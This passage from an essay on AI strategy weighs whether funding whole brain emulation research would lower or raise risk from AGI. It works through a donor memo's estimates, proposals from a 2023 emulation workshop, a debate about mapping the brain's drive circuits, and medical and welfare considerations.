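The memo's 12-month figure also applies only if the halt begins once AI is close to AGI or beyond it. If governments halted AI today, finishing an emulation might take 20 years. Suppose, generously, that $100 million saved one of those years. The chance that saving that year mattered would be at most 1.8%, twice the memo's best case, and only if halts lasted 20 years on average. If they averaged five years, the chance would be 0.4%.

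The estimate counts only the benefit. The memo separately calculates that $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward by about 0.8 days and calls this negligible, but the benefit is also tiny. If each extra year to prepare for AGI lowers the risk by one percentage point, losing 0.8 days adds about 0.002 percentage points of risk, seven times as much as the research removes.

On the memo's central figures, emulation research therefore increases risk overall if a year of preparation reduces risk by more than about 0.14 percentage points. If a year reduces it by one point, the favourable world would need a probability of about 7% for the benefit to equal the harm. The author thinks the research will most likely have no effect on AI timelines, and the harm would be smaller for a project that avoided the brain's learning rules. But a donor can't consistently dismiss the harm as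 too small to matter while counting a smaller benefit.

### Replies from people who favour the work

Sandberg co-chaired Foresight's workshop, which brought thirty researchers to Oxfordshire in May 2023. Many people had come to expect AGI sooner, and the organisers wanted to know whether emulation could catch up. Their report says that hastening emulation makes sense only if AGI isn't extremely close, if a concerted effort could speed up emulation significantly, and if that effort wouldn't create other risks or ethical problems.

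Some speakers thought the work could be done very quickly. Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years, with a scan that would take less than a year and cost under $100 million. That now looks far too optimistic. The memo's price for the microscopes alone is forty times as much, and three years later there is still no complete map of a mouse brain.

David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, presented a plan for a world in which AGI is ten years away. He would combine expansion microscopy with fluorescent labels, test the method on human brain slices and organoids (small lumps of brain tissue grown in a dish), and use AI to fill in missing parameters. The organiser of a later online dialogue, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, called the proposal "huge if true".

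Another group proposed spending about $10 million on a "lo-fi" mouse upload. They would record video and audio throughout a mouse's life, train a neural network on the recordings, and then scan the brain to check whether the network matched it. The researchers hoped they wouldn't have to solve neuroscience first.

These plans are fast because they use machine learning to fill gaps in what researchers know, but this also makes the emulation a less faithful copy. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes a hypothetical emulation that behaves like the person for 30 seconds, then slowly becomes more alien as its inhuman learning rules take effect. So the methods most likely to produce an emulation before AGI are also the least likely to preserve the human motives that made emulation attractive.

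Workshop participants voted on which projects to fund, and the three winners shared $6,000. The largest grant, $3,000, went to a survey of scanning methods. The second went to a plan to emulate the simplest possible set of neurons and verify that the copy had kept a memory. That experiment would be valuable whatever one thinks about AI, because it would test whether a scan can capture what an animal has learned.

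#### Does the research have to reveal the brain's algorithms?

In Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene conclude that emulation research may not help AI much, because a team can copy a brain without understanding its algorithms. Their conclusion is more plausible for research on scanning than for research on cell models, which have to describe how the brain learns.

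In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a commenter who appears to be Byrnes agrees that an unspecified emulation project would probably do harm, but defends a programme to map the brain's connections. He thinks a whole-brain map would add little to what AI developers can learn from the cortex, because thousands of small studies have already examined it in detail.

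He expects the map to help with the innate drives, which depend on a few thousand distinct groups of neurons. Researchers now characterise about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, 2,000 groups would take two centuries. A map could show which ones to study first, even if no one ever finishes an emulation.

The essay's author replies that AI safety researchers have often accepted a little acceleration for a lot of safety, with bad results, and that funders have been poor at telling good trades from bad ones. He compares the choice to shopping at a used-car lot that probably has a good car, but where the buyer can't tell which one it is. The commenter answers that past failures justify suspicion, but funders still have to examine each proposal. On strategy, the author puts more weight on delaying AGI and the commenter more on preparing for it.

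The commenter has the stronger argument about maps. His proposal is more specific than most proposals for emulation as a whole, because he identifies the brain regions, what knowledge they should provide, and why AI developers would gain little from it.

The essay also allows an exception. If another group had already worked out the brain's dangerous algorithms but hadn't yet turned them into AGI, an emulation project would have few secrets left to reveal. It might then make sense to race to finish a human emulation. In the inequality above, the extra q from the project would be close to zero. But p would also have to be substantial, and by then the project might have very little time.

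#### A weaker safety rationale

Schons began a year of studying what emulation would take because he wanted to limit the dangers of advanced AI. He hoped that putting human thought and behaviour into AI models would make them share more of our values. He now writes that he is "less certain about this assumption, given the velocity of AI development". He still wants to build emulations, but mainly for other reasons.

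His revised view fits the evidence better than the optimism of 2023. There is a reasonable case for small experiments and maps of the circuits behind human drives. A large general programme to hasten human emulation makes sense only if AGI is decades away or AI development halts for a long time, and only if the emulations would be accurate enough to trust.

### Other reasons to want emulation

For medicine and science, it matters much less which technology comes first. Schons sees emulations mainly as tools for discovery. Researchers could try some experiments on a computer before repeating them in animals or people, which he thinks would be useful in mental health. They could also test how the firing of neurons relates to personality and consciousness.

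Partial success, a concern in the essay on partial emulations, has some value for medical research. A medical researcher would be glad to have a good model of part of a mouse brain, and should compare its cost with that of other medical research, not with small changes in catastrophic risk.

Medical projects can still help AI developers. A map of one small circuit probably reveals little about learning, but a virtual brain for testing antidepressants would have to show how the drugs change learning and emotion over weeks. Its builders would need to know the rules by which synapses slowly change, so the most useful models for psychiatry may also be among the most useful for developing brain-inspired AI.

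Emulations also raise the question of whether the model can suffer. If it can, a laboratory that replaces a thousand mice with a thousand accurate emulations may not reduce suffering at all. Robert Long, then at the Center for AI Safety, told the workshop that emulations are an easy case for thinking about AI welfare because they resemble humans closely. Saad (2025) describes progress towards detailed emulations as modest compared with progress in deep learning, but still considers their moral status worth discussing well before they arrive.

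People who hope to survive as emulations have less reason to hurry than one might expect. If AGI arrives safely, it could finish the technology within a few years, and on the memo's estimate, spending $100 million now would bring emulation forward by about nine days. If AGI ends in catastrophe, they won't be emulated. Someone who expects to die before the technology is ready would probably gain more from better brain preservation, although many neuroscientists doubt that a preserved brain holds enough information for an emulation.
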